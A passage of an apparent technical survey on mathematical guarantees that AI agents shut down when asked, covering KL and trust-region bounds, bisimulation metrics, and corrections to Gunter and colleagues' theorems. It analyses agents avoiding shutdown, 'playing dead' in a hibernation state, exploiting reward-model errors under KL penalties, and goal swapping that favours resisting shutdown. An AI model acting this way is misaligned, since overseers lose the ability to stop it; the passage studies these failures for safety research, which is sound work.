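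*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) turned a discounted version of this argument into a training algorithm. Each update maximises a first-order estimate of the new policy's performance while keeping that policy within a "trust region" around the old one. The underlying theorem bounds the estimate's error by 4γ·A_max·α²/(1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest absolute advantage. Discounting by γ has the same effect as ending the run with probability 1 − γ at each step, so 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the expected run length.

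*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar bound for costs, such as a penalty for entering a dangerous state. It uses the average policy distance over the states the old policy visits instead of the maximum. The error term is 2γε/(1 − γ)² times this average, where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. With γ = 0.99, a policy distance of 0.001 in every state and a one-off cost of 1 for failing, ε is at most 0.001 and the error is at most 0.0198, close to the 0.02 that 2(ατ)² gives for runs of 100 steps. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) gives a version for runs of fixed length, with an error factor that grows with the number of steps.

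### Average reward and Kemeny's constant

Discounted bounds do not carry over to long-run behaviour. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, show that when these bounds are rescaled to reward per step, the lower bound on the change in performance falls to minus infinity as γ approaches 1. Their replacement uses Kemeny's constant, K, the mean number of steps an irreducible chain takes to reach a state drawn at random from its stationary distribution. K is the same for every starting state. They prove that the total variation distance between the old and new stationary distributions is at most K − 1 times the distance between the two policies, averaged over the old policy's visits to states. This K is the new policy's, which the developer may not know in advance, so Zhang and Ross use the largest K for any policy.

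Breen and Kirkland explain in *A Structured Condition Number for Kemeny's Constant* why that maximum can be a problem. If a chain stays put with probability 1 − a and otherwise moves as before, its stationary distribution is unchanged, but its mean travel times grow by a factor of 1/a. No multiple of the size of the change can bound this growth. They also note that K − 1 is a condition number for the stationary distribution and is never smaller than κ₆.

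Zhang and Ross assume that the chain has a single recurrent set, meaning a set of states it keeps returning to. The restart chain satisfies this assumption, but an agent with both a shutdown state and a trap state does not. For the restart chain, K − 1 is 2.97 in the example, compared with 1.96 for κ₆, and stays below 3 whatever the agent does in R. Converting back to shutdown probabilities again multiplies the result by 1 + τ. The final bound is at most three times Σ N(s) αₛ, so the direct argument is still better. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the average-reward bounds to limits on costs, also for chains with a single recurrent set.

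### Divergence over a whole run

Total variation distance has a serious drawback for long runs: the bound adds up every step's distance as if all the changes pushed the agent towards failure. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence behaves better. For two distributions p and q, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q), computed with natural logarithms, is measured in nats. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, and it is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under p but zero probability under q. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between p and q is at most √(KL(p‖q)/2).

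The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and environment probabilities. If only the policy has changed, the environment's factors cancel in the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the same run, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. The divergence between whole runs is therefore

D = KL(new runs‖old runs) = Σₛ N′(s) · KL(π′(· | s)‖π(· | s)).

Sorting the runs into two groups, those that reach shutdown and those that do not, cannot increase the divergence. Hence

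f′ log(f′/f) + (1 − f′) log((1 − f′)/(1 − f)) ≤ D.

The left side is the binary KL divergence between the two failure probabilities. It grows as f′ rises above f, so one can solve numerically for the largest f′ that satisfies the inequality. If the environment changes too, D must also include the environment's divergence.

Suppose an agent runs for 10⁴ steps, its new policy differs from the old one by 10⁻⁶ nats per step, and the old failure probability is 10⁻⁶. The total divergence is 0.01 nats. The table compares three ways of limiting the increase in the failure probability.

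| Method | Calculation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Add up per-step distances | 10⁴ × √(10⁻⁶/2) | 7 |
| Apply Pinsker's inequality to the whole run | √(0.01/2) | 0.07 |
| Solve the binary KL inequality | numerical | 0.0016 |

The limit of 7 is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the whole run lowers the limit by a factor of √10⁴ = 100, because the square root is taken after adding up the steps. The binary inequality also uses the fact that failures were rare to begin with, since making a very rare event common requires a large divergence.

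No tighter limit can be derived from D and f alone. Suppose the agent's probability of an irreversible mistake at each step rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.57 × 10⁻⁷. The divergence is only 10⁻⁶ nats per step, but over 10⁴ steps the failure probability rises by a factor of about 1,600, from 10⁻⁶ to 0.00157, which is the limit in the table before rounding.

The next table shows how quickly the limit weakens as the total divergence grows, again starting from a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

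| Total divergence D (nats) | Largest possible f′ |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00023 |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.76 |

A KL divergence of one nat between the new and old policies over an entire run can raise the probability of failure from one in a million to about 9.5%. At 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, failure can become certain.

The KL bound also rules out endless postponement. If the old policy's runs always end, a new policy whose runs might never end has infinite divergence from it. In the example, always going back to work adds log(1/0.02) = 3.9 nats to the divergence at each request, and because the requests never stop, the total is infinite.

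Gunter and colleagues name a KL version of their stability result as future work, because developers use KL penalties to keep fine-tuned language models close to their base models. The binary inequality is such a result for a fixed environment. It requires only the old failure probability and the total divergence, not the expected run length or the number of states.

### Whose visits, and in which direction

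The binary inequality requires the divergence of the new policy from the old one, KL(new‖old), summed over the states the new policy visits. Published algorithms control different quantities. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) describes the constraint in trust region policy optimisation as KL(old‖new), averaged over the states the old policy visits. Achiam and colleagues use KL(new‖old), but also average it over the old policy's visits. The following table applies each version to the example of 10⁴ steps and 10⁻⁶ nats per step.

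| Divergence | Averaged over the visits of | Used in | Limit on f′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(new‖old) | new policy | fine-tuning penalties | 0.0016 |
| KL(old‖new) | old policy | trust region policy optimisation | 0.010 |
| KL(new‖old) | old policy | constrained policy optimisation | 7, from the additive bound |

The limit in the middle row comes from the same inequality with f and f′ exchanged. In that direction, a divergence of one nat would allow a failure probability of 63%, as well as failures that were impossible before. If the new policy takes an irreversible action with probability 0.01 that the old policy never took, KL(old‖new) is only 0.01, while KL(new‖old) is infinite. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), on training language models, states that the trust-region guarantee holds in either direction because Pinsker's inequality limits the same distance both ways.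 That is correct for average performance, but the direction matters a great deal for rare failures.

In the last row, the divergence and the visits come from different policies, so the total is not a divergence between runs. The additive bound still applies, since it also uses the old policy's visits, but gives no useful limit here. Achiam and colleagues' own guarantee has the same problem. If each update may move the policy by an average of 0.01 nats and γ = 0.99, the expected cost may exceed its limit by up to 1,400ε. They acknowledge that the updates their theory can fully justify would be too small in practice, and they use larger ones. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on the same trust-region theorem for language models.

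A fine-tuning penalty controls the right divergence for a shutdown guarantee. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well on a reward function learned from human judgements. Training subtracts β times KL(new‖base) from the reward, where β sets the penalty's strength, and measures the divergence in the states the new policy reaches. The divergence per token still has to be summed over a run, and the total can be large even when each token adds little.

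### Whether KL penalties prevent rare bad behaviour

A penalty on D is weaker than a limit, because the agent can still accept a large D in exchange for enough reward. Suppose the agent's choices fully determine its run, as when a language model writes text on its own. The policy that maximises expected reward minus βD multiplies the old probability of each run by e^(U/β), where U is the run's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If runs that avoid shutdown receive u more reward than the others, the odds of failure rise by a factor of e^(u/β). If those odds start at one in a million, a bonus of 13.8β makes failure as likely as shutdown. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to measure D after training, because the presence of a penalty doesn't show that D is small.

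The base model may also be a poor substitute for the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that has to stay close to a model trained to predict a trusted human. The model may give a small probability to an action the human would never take, because its data cannot rule that action out. A new policy that copies the model then has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the human. The f in the binary inequality is the base model's failure probability, and substituting the human's much lower probability would produce a false guarantee.

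Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that assigns probability to every computable explanation of its data, with more going to simpler ones. One such explanation is "act like the human until some event E happens for the first time, then maximise reward". Before E happens, this fits the data exactly as well as plain imitation, so the data cannot rule it out. Its probability relative to plain imitation is at least 2^(−Δ), where Δ is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the event, the reward function and the target reward level. Once E has happened, an agent can therefore switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking and incur a total penalty of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

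An experiment with a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, tested for a similar effect. The trained agent played a teacher, and the unmodified base model played a student. The agent received more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, and had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a transcript of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its KL budget at the start, because once both sides had fallen silent, the base model predicted more silence.

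With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always produce a behaviour that the base model shows once in about 22,000 runs. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so they conclude that the agent had moved further from the human data than from the model. When they lengthened the transcript without raising the budget, silence was at least as common, although the divergence per token had fallen. They therefore advise practitioners to track the total divergence. The experiment involved only a few training runs and a harmless behaviour, but it supports the central step of the theory, that an agent can push an imitative model into a simple pattern and keep it there with little divergence.

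Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal for the flawed reward, even if the base policy is the trusted human. A KL limit at least rules out actions that the base policy would never take. They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the human. But the exact method is intractable, and they knew of no practical approximation.

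Kwa and colleagues identify another weakness, which depends on the errors in the reward function. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. If reward errors under the base model are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily little divergence while being no more useful than the base model. On a tiny fraction of occasions, these policies produce an output with an enormous, mistaken reward. Raising an output's probability from q to a adds only about a·log(a/q) nats of divergence when a is much larger than q.

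This does not contradict the binary inequality. The divergence still limits how often the bad outputs occur, but not how bad they are, and maximizing the reward favors using the allowed divergence on them. In tests on two open reward models, Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. The best-scoring text they found by direct search was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. They also prove that a KL penalty can lead to good results when errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, although they expect independence to fail in practice.

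### Agents that re-optimise

All these bounds require the change in the policy to be small. But a small change in an agent's reward or environment can change its policy a lot if the agent then recomputes the best policy. When two actions have nearly equal value, a tiny change can reverse which one is better.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give a condition that shows where this happens. Suppose shutting down earns a reward once, while staying on lets the agent collect another reward repeatedly. Shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is at least V times the other reward, where V is the expected discounted number of visits to the rewarding state. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a state the agent can stay in forever, V is 100. If the shutdown reward is 1, raising the reward for staying on from 0.0099 to 0.0101 per step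 moves an optimal agent's shutdown probability from 1 to 0.

The additive bound still holds in this case, but it is uninformative because the policy distance in the deciding state is 1. A KL penalty would make the jump smaller. In the same example with β = 0.1, and assuming the agent controls its whole run, the change would multiply the odds of avoiding shutdown by about 1.22. The penalty preserves stability by preventing the agent from fully optimising. Gunter and colleagues use a different method for nearly optimal policies, which compares rewards as well as transitions.

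An agent that learns during deployment can still be modeled as a fixed Markov chain if its memory is part of the state. But the difficulty remains within the chain, because a small difference in experience may lead to a state with a very different policy.

### Shutdown in situations the agent never saw in training

Krakovna and Kramar also consider how training leaves an agent's goal undetermined. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which assigns a reward to each state, and acts optimally for it. Many goals would have produced the same behaviour in training, and these form the "training-compatible" set. The agent then reaches a new state in which one action certainly leads to shutdown and the others keep it running.

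Any training-compatible goal for which shutting down is best can be turned into one for which avoiding shutdown is better, by swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can reach and keep revisiting. The new goal is also training-compatible because neither state appeared in training. The agent now does better by avoiding shutdown because it can repeatedly visit the state with the larger reward. If there are n suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has n distinct counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This fraction is half if n = 1, 90% if n = 9 and 99.9% if n = 999.

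The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and no reward is negative.
- The agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.
- The discount factor is high enough for the expected discounted visits to each of the n states to exceed 1.
- To turn the fraction of goals into a probability, training must pick a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set.

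The argument depends most on the last assumption. Training may favour some goals over others, such as those that treat shutdown the same way in new situations as in familiar ones. If it does, counting goals does not tell us how likely each one is. Krakovna and Kramar call for work on whether their assumptions hold. Even so, the swapping argument shows that good behaviour in training does not by itself constrain an optimal agent's choices in states that training never reached.

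Perturbation bounds can limit how much that gap matters, though they cannot fill it. If every unfamiliar state counts as a trap, entering one is a new way to avoid shutdown, like those considered earlier. If the agent enters one with probability at most x per step, the shutdown probability falls by at most xτ, whatever goal the agent has learned.

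## Stability theorems stated for shutdown

Bounds that assume a small change in the policy cannot cover agents that re-optimise. Gunter and colleagues prove one theorem for agents whose policy stays fixed, such as language models, and another for agents that re-optimise. The second compares whole decision processes, including their rewards. If every nearly optimal policy shuts down soon in one process, the same is true in any process close enough to it, unless the other process contains a state that closely resembles shutdown but allows the agent to come back.

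### A distance between decision processes

Total variation distance needs a fixed list of states, so it cannot compare a test environment with a deployment environment that has different states. A bisimulation metric measures how differently an agent can fare from two states. Two states are close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are also close. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) proposed such metrics for the states of a single process, and later authors extended them to pairs of processes.

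Write u₁(s, a) and u₂(s, a) for the rewards in the two processes, T₁ and T₂ for their transition probabilities, and γ for the discount factor. The distance between state s₁ of one process and state s₂ of the other is

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [(1 − γ) |u₁(s₁, a) − u₂(s₂, a)| + γ C(T₁(· | s₁, a), T₂(· | s₂, a))].

Here C is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of x · d(s, s′) over all ways of turning one distribution into the other, where x is the probability moved from s to s′. The definition of d refers to itself, so one computes d by starting with zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. If rewards differ by at most 1 and γ = 0.99, about 920 rounds bring the error below 0.0001.

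The Hausdorff distance between two processes is the largest distance from a state in either process to its nearest state in the other.

A proof that uses such a metric needs the triangle inequality, which states that a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct distance. Gunter and colleagues' proof of it is circular, because the step that splits the Wasserstein term assumes the inequality. Tao, Xu and You (2025) prove the inequality by induction in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*. They also bound the distance between two processes that have the same states and the same rewards, all between 0 and 1. If no action's row of transition probabilities changes by more than δ, each state is at most γδ/(1 − γ) from its counterpart. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.099.

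### The theorem for nearly optimal agents

A policy is ε-optimal if, from every state, its expected discounted reward is within ε of the best achievable. Gunter and colleagues count a process as safe if, under every ε-optimal policy, the expected time to shutdown from every state is at most τ₀ steps.

An agent in state W can either finish its only task, which earns a reward of 1 and leads to Off, or wait, which earns nothing and leaves it in W. With γ = 0.99, a policy that waits with probability q at each step loses 0.01q/(1 − 0.99q) compared with finishing at once. This loss is below 0.05 only if q is below about 0.84. So every 0.05-optimal policy shuts down within 6.3 steps on average, and the process is safe with ε = 0.05 and τ₀ = 6.3.

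Gunter and colleagues prove that for every process that is safe in this sense, there is a distance ρ > 0 such that the following holds for any other process within Hausdorff distance ρ. If each of the other process's shutdown states is more than √ρ away from all its other states, a condition they call isolation, then every ε/2-optimal policy in that process has an expected time to shutdown of at most τ₀ + 1. The 1 can be replaced by any smaller positive number, but ρ must then be smaller.

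The theorem rules out sudden reversals by assuming some slack. In the earlier example, where shutting down was worth 1 and staying on 0.99, this assumption holds only for ε below 0.01, because otherwise staying on forever is ε-optimal. The permitted distance ρ must then be small enough that no change within it causes the reversal.

The proof has five steps:

1. Merge any states of the nominal process that are at distance zero from each other.
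2. Choose ρ below half the smallest distance between the remaining states. Every state of the perturbed process then has exactly one counterpart in the nominal one.
3. Use isolation to show that no working state has a shutdown state as its counterpart. Such a state would be within 2ρ of a real shutdown state, which isolation forbids if ρ is below 1/4.
4. Turn the distance into a row change. Moving probability between states that are √ρ apart costs at least √ρ per unit, and the total cost is below ρ/γ. So the row change is at most √ρ/γ.
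5. Show that an ε/2-optimal policy in the perturbed process is ε-optimal in the nominal one, and that the small row change adds at most one step to its expected run length.

Two details need repair. One is that the lemma behind step 4 requires all states of the perturbed process to be well separated, but a state may have split into several near-copies, as in the paper's illustration. Comparing the total probability of each group of copies fixes this.

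The other problem is that the metric ignores which states count as shutdown. Suppose the nominal process has two shutdown states, and nearly optimal agents avoid one of them because it carries a penalty. Let the perturbed process be identical, except that only the penalised state counts as shutdown. The distance between the processes is zero and the isolation condition holds, but nearly optimal agents in the perturbed process never shut down. The theorem therefore also has to assume that the shutdown states of the two processes correspond.

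Gunter and colleagues give no formula for ρ, but we can estimate it from the run length. Subtracting the one-step equation τ = 1 + Qτ from τ′ = 1 + Q′τ′ gives

τ′ − τ = N(Q′ − Q)τ′.

If no row changes by more than δ, and δτ₀ is below 1, the longest expected run length rises from τ₀ to at most τ₀/(1 − δτ₀). The increase is at most one step if δ ≤ 1/(τ₀(τ₀ + 1)). For τ₀ = 100, this guarantee requires δ to be below about 0.0001. If the states are only √ρ apart, ρ must be at most about 10⁻⁸ for τ₀ = 100 and about 10⁻¹⁶ for τ₀ = 10,000.

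The theorem does not apply to the four-state example, because an agent with any chance of ending in a trap has an infinite expected time to shutdown. Gunter and colleagues point out that requiring shutdown with probability 1 may be too strict for language models, which give every possible output some probability.

### Playing dead

The isolation condition excludes what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". They add a state that is nearly indistinguishable from shutdown in the metric but that the agent can leave, and they redirect every route into shutdown to this new state. They compare this with digital organisms that behaved similarly in computational evolution experiments.

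In the single-task example, the new state is H, for hibernation. Finishing the task still earns 1 but now leads to H instead of Off. In H, the agent can stay put for no reward or try to return to W. Trying earns a reward of x and succeeds with probability x, where x is one in a million.

To find the distance between Off and H, compare what happens when the agent tries to return. The rewards differ by x. With probability 1 − x the agent remains in H, and with probability x it is in W, which is about 0.01 from Off. Hence

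d(Off, H) ≈ 0.01x + 0.99[(1 − x) d(Off, H) + 0.01x],

which gives d(Off, H) ≈ 2x, or 0.000002. The Hausdorff distance between the two processes is about the same. For a perturbed process that far away, isolation would require Off to be at least √0.000002 ≈ 0.0014 from every other state, and H is far closer than that.

The row nevertheless changes by 1 in total variation distance, the maximum possible, because finishing used to lead to Off with probability 1 and now leads to H with probability 1. This distance depends only on H and Off being different states. The metric measures only differences in discounted reward, and an agent in H waits a million steps on average before it returns. By then, discounting has made its future rewards negligible.

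The additive bound detects the problem. If H replaces Off in the four-state example, row R changes by 0.979. The agent visits R 1.02 times on average, so the bound on the loss is 0.999, the entire nominal shutdown probability. The true loss is the same because Off can no longer be reached.

Gunter and colleagues also claim in their proof that nearly optimal policies keep returning to work forever. In the single-task example, the opportunity to return is worth only about 0.0002, so a policy that stays in H forever is nearly optimal unless the tolerance ε is smaller than that. This policy counts as unsafe because H is not Off, even though the agent never does anything again. The construction therefore shows that the metric does not distinguish real shutdown from a state with a way out, but not that a nearly optimal agent has much reason to use that way out.

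### Distances that do not discount the future

A metric without discounting would distinguish H from Off, because late differences would count in full. But when γ = 1, the repeated calculation in the definition above no longer shrinks errors, and many functions d may satisfy the equation. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, resolve this ambiguity by defining the distance through a game. The first player picks an action in one of the two states, trying to expose a difference. The second player responds with an action in the other state and chooses how to pair the possible next states. The distance is the total difference in rewards when both play optimally.

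This value is unique but can be infinite. In the single-task example, an agent in H can return and collect the task's reward repeatedly, so H is infinitely far from Off. However, a trap that earns any constant reward is also infinitely far from Off, and an infinite distance gives no useful bound.

For a fixed policy, there is an undiscounted distance between states that compares labels instead of rewards and never exceeds 1. Here Off has the label "off" and every other state has the label "on". One copy of the chain starts in state s and another in state t, and their steps are drawn jointly, with each copy following its own transition probabilities. The distance between s and t is the lowest probability, over all ways of drawing the steps jointly, that the two copies ever have different labels.

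If the labels never differ, either both copies reach Off or neither does, so the distance is an upper bound on the difference between the two shutdown probabilities. The bound can be very loose, because the labels have to agree at every step. In the four-state example, W and R have the same shutdown probability, but a copy in R switches to "off" at the next step with probability 0.979 while a copy in W stays "on", so their distance is at least 0.979.

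H can also be labeled "off", because it looks like shutdown from outside. With that label, the distance between H and Off is 0 if the agent never returns from H, but 1 if it returns with any positive probability per step. The same jump occurs in the earlier example from Fatmi and colleagues. The undiscounted distance thus detects playing dead, but a small error in the transition probabilities can change it abruptly.

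In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) determine exactly when such jumps can occur. Two copies of the chain may eventually show different labels, meet in the same state, after which they can move together, or stay apart forever while always showing the same labels. A small change in the chain can make the labels differ in the third case. The distance is continuous exactly when the copies' steps can be drawn jointly so that the probability of differing labels is at its minimum and the copies meet in all other cases.

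They call two states robustly bisimilar if the copies can be made to meet with probability 1. Their 2025 paper proved that this condition keeps the distance near zero under small changes. The 2026 paper proves that the condition is also necessary, and extends the result to pairs of states whose distance is not zero. In its opening example, a state s is at distance 0.05 from both t and u. As a parameter rises from zero, the distance from s to t grows in proportion, but the distance from s to u jumps to 1.

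The algorithm finds all pairs of states for which a jump is possible. It starts with the pairs at distance zero that are not robustly bisimilar. It then adds any pair for which every optimal way of matching the next steps leads, with positive probability, to a pair already on the list, and repeats this until no more pairs can be added. Each check is a network-flow problem, so the running time is polynomial in the number of states.

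In tests on standard verification models, the algorithm found that the distance was continuous for only 34.6% of pairs in a protocol model with 89 states, but for 94.6% in a model of coupled oscillators with 57 states. Checking continuity usually took no longer than computing the distances, but the distance calculation ran out of memory on larger models. The largest model with reported jumps has 173 states, so the method suits coarse models of an agent, not the agent's full state space. How far the distance can jump remains an open question.

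Some changes are less dangerous if they cannot add new transitions. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) studies states that remain equivalent whatever probabilities the existing transitions have. It proves that if two states stay equivalent under all sufficiently small changes to these probabilities, they stay equivalent under larger ones too. Such states are safe to merge when the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. This condition would not exclude playing dead, which depends on a new transition out.

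Discounting makes the distance continuous, as Fatmi and colleagues mention in their 2025 paper. However, it also gives almost no weight to differences that appear late enough. For shutdown, a developer therefore has to choose the discount factor γ so that 1/(1 − γ) is at least as long as the time the agent must stay off.

### Fixed policies and embeddings

The other theorem of Gunter and colleagues requires neither rewards nor optimality. It covers policies that vary smoothly with their input, including language models. A language model's state in the chain includes an embedding of the input, which is the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes. Gunter and colleagues suggest using a middle layer because it can contain information that never appears in the output.

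Two slightly different wordings of a user's question have nearby embeddings. Moving from testing to deployment therefore shifts the positions of the states, and the model's action probabilities shift with them. Let b be an upper limit on how fast these probabilities can change, so that moving an embedding a distance z changes them by at most bz when one adds up the absolute changes. The size of the whole change is

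Z = ½ |S| b Σₛ |Δs| + Σ |ΔT(s′ | s, a)|,

where |S| is the number of states, |Δs| is the distance by which the embedding of state s moves, and the last sum runs over all states, actions and next states.

The theorem states that the shutdown probability is lower semicontinuous, and it also limits the fall. For every process there is a threshold such that, if Z is below it, the loss of shutdown probability is less than

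(1 − λ)⁻¹ (1 + (1 − λ)⁻¹) |S_safe| Z,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q and |S_safe| is the number of shutdown states. The threshold depends on the process, and the theorem gives no way to calculate it.

### A smaller constant without a threshold

The exact formula for the change in h gives a much smaller constant. The formula implies that the loss for a run starting in state i is at most the sum of Nᵢⱼδⱼ over all working states j, where δⱼ is the row change in state j. The remaining step is to show that no entry of N exceeds 1/(1 − λ).

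A chain that starts in i has to reach j before it can make any visits there, so Nᵢⱼ ≤ Nⱼⱼ. Now let p be the probability that a chain started in j ever returns to j. After each return the situation is the same as at the start, so

Nⱼⱼ = 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p).

To compare p with λ, let a visit to j at step n have weight zⁿ, where 1 ≤ z < 1/λ. The expected total weight of all visits to j is the diagonal entry for j in I + zQ + z²Q² + …, which is finite because the largest eigenvalue of zQ is zλ < 1. Let pₙ be the probability that the chain first returns to j at step n, and let q = Σₙ pₙzⁿ. The expected total weight also equals 1 + q + q² + …, so q < 1. Every return takes at least one step, so zp ≤ q < 1, and therefore p < 1/z. Letting z approach 1/λ gives p ≤ λ, and hence Nⱼⱼ ≤ 1/(1 − λ).

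Each δⱼ is half the sum of the absolute changes in row j. So the loss of shutdown probability is at most

½ (1 − λ)⁻¹ × (the sum of the absolute changes in all entries of the transition matrix).

This holds for changes of any size. The constant is smaller than the published one by a factor of 2(1 + (1 − λ)⁻¹)|S_safe|, which is at least 4.

In the four-state example, λ = 0.9902 and 1/(1 − λ) = 102.06. If 0.001 of probability moves from W's self-loop to Trap, the absolute changes add up to 0.002. The published constant then limits the loss to 21, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The smaller constant limits it to 0.102, and the true loss is 0.093.

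The extra factor in the published constant comes from an error in the appendix. The proof expands powers of Q + ΔQ with the binomial theorem, which works only if Q and ΔQ commute (their product is the same in either order), and matrices generally do not. The correct first-order effect of a change in Q is N(ΔQ)Nr, where r again contains the one-step probabilities of shutdown. Since Nr = h, which never exceeds 1, only one factor of N remains. The appendix has N²(ΔQ)r instead, so both factors remain and the constant contains (1 − λ)⁻².

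For the leak at W, the expression in the appendix predicts no loss, because W has no direct transition to Off and so r is zero there. The correct expression predicts a loss of 0.102.

The theorem still holds, since its constant is larger than the one derived above, and it does not need the threshold. But a developer who relied on the published constant would have to meet a far stricter requirement than necessary. To keep the example's shutdown probability above 0.99 when a single row changes, the developer would have to limit that change to 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ using the published constant, but only to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ using the smaller one.

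### Removing the number of states

The factor |S| in the definition of Z is also unnecessary, and it inflates Z far more for language models. If an embedding moves by |Δs|, the absolute changes in the action probabilities add up to at most b|Δs|, so the row change is at most half of that. Gunter and colleagues apply this limit to each entry of the row separately and then add up the results, which multiplies the limit by the number of states. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens, so even an imperceptible shift in the embeddings would give an enormous Z.

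Working with whole rows avoids this. Let βₛ be the largest row change, over all actions, in how the environment responds in state s. Then

h − h′ ≤ Σₛ N(s) (½ b |Δs| + βₛ),

where N(s) is again the expected number of visits to s. States that the agent hardly ever visits now contribute almost nothing. If the environment responds exactly as before, the loss is at most b/2 times the expected total distance by which the embeddings shift over a run.

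This version is far more practical but still demanding for long runs. Suppose b = 2 and the agent emits 1,000 tokens on average before it shuts down. To keep the loss below 0.01, the embeddings can move by only 0.00001 on average. A small b would help, but Gunter and colleagues warn that the derivative of a real model's policy may be very large.

### The largest eigenvalue does not measure run length

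In a caveat about the strength of their bounds, Gunter and colleagues expect 1/(1 − λ) to approximate the expected time to shutdown well. It does in the four-state example, where it equals 102.06 and the run length is 103.06. But the approximation is far too low for an agent that always moves to the next state in a long line of n working states and shuts down after the last one. The agent never returns to any state, so Qⁿ = 0, every eigenvalue of Q is 0 and 1/(1 − λ) = 1, while the expected run length is n.

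The derivation above explains the discrepancy. 1/(1 − λ) bounds the expected number of visits to any single state, whereas the run length is the total number of visits to all of them. With m working states, the longest expected run length lies between 1/(1 − λ) and m/(1 − λ). The approximation is therefore good for an agent that spends most of its time in one state, and poor for one that passes through many states once each. A language model writing a long text passes through many states, because every token it adds produces a new input.

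The bound with the smaller constant still holds on the line because it sums the changes over all rows. If every state loses probability x to a trap, the bound on the loss is nx, which is close to the true loss when nx is small. Multiplying the largest row change by 1/(1 − λ) instead would give x, which is too small by a factor of about n.

The published proof has another gap, because it treats the largest eigenvalue of N as a limit on how much N can enlarge a vector. On the line, every eigenvalue of N is 1, but multiplying N by a column of ones gives n in the first entry.

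### Other limits on using the theorems

Gunter and colleagues doubt that their bounds are strong enough to be useful in practice, because the changes the bounds permit may be smaller than any realistic control over the environment could guarantee. They suggest testing whether agents that meet the theorems' conditions withstand larger changes than the proofs allow.

Another drawback of the theorem for nearly optimal agents is that using it requires computing the metric. In the worst case, the number of operations grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states. For two processes with 1,000 states each, one round of the calculation takes on the order of 10¹⁶ operations per action, or about a million if every action has a single certain outcome.

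The metric also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward changes the distance but leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the single-task example, doubling the rewards moves W by 0.01, the same as its original distance from Off. Gunter and colleagues propose rescaling the two reward functions to match as closely as possible before comparing them.

To apply the theorem, the developer has to know the reward function that the agent nearly maximises. The reward need not reflect human values, as long as nearly optimal policies shut down. But if training has produced an agent with a different goal, the theorem gives no assurance about what it will do. Gunter and colleagues see more promise in restricted settings, such as games, where near-optimality may be achievable.

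The guarantee may weaken as language models become more capable. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its embeddings of test and deployment inputs will be further apart, and the bound on the loss grows with that distance. A developer can detect this by comparing the embeddings directly.

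## Measuring the chain and the size of the change

Every bound so far needs a nominal chain and a limit on how much its transition probabilities can change. A modeller can read the chain from the rules of a board game or a communication protocol, but for an AI agent, someone has to estimate both the chain and the limit.

### From recorded runs to a chain

*ProbGuard* learns its chain from records of an agent's runs. An expert first chooses predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the situation. For a robot that must not leave a stove unattended, they are "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away for longer than the limit". Each state is a list of the predicates' truth values, so n predicates give at most 2ⁿ states. The expert also rules out impossible transitions, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination.

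The system then counts transitions. With raw counts, any transition that nobody has seen gets probability zero. ProbGuard avoids this by Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every transition the expert allows. If the records contain nᵢ steps from state i, of which nᵢⱼ lead to j, and the expert allows aᵢ possible next states, the estimate is

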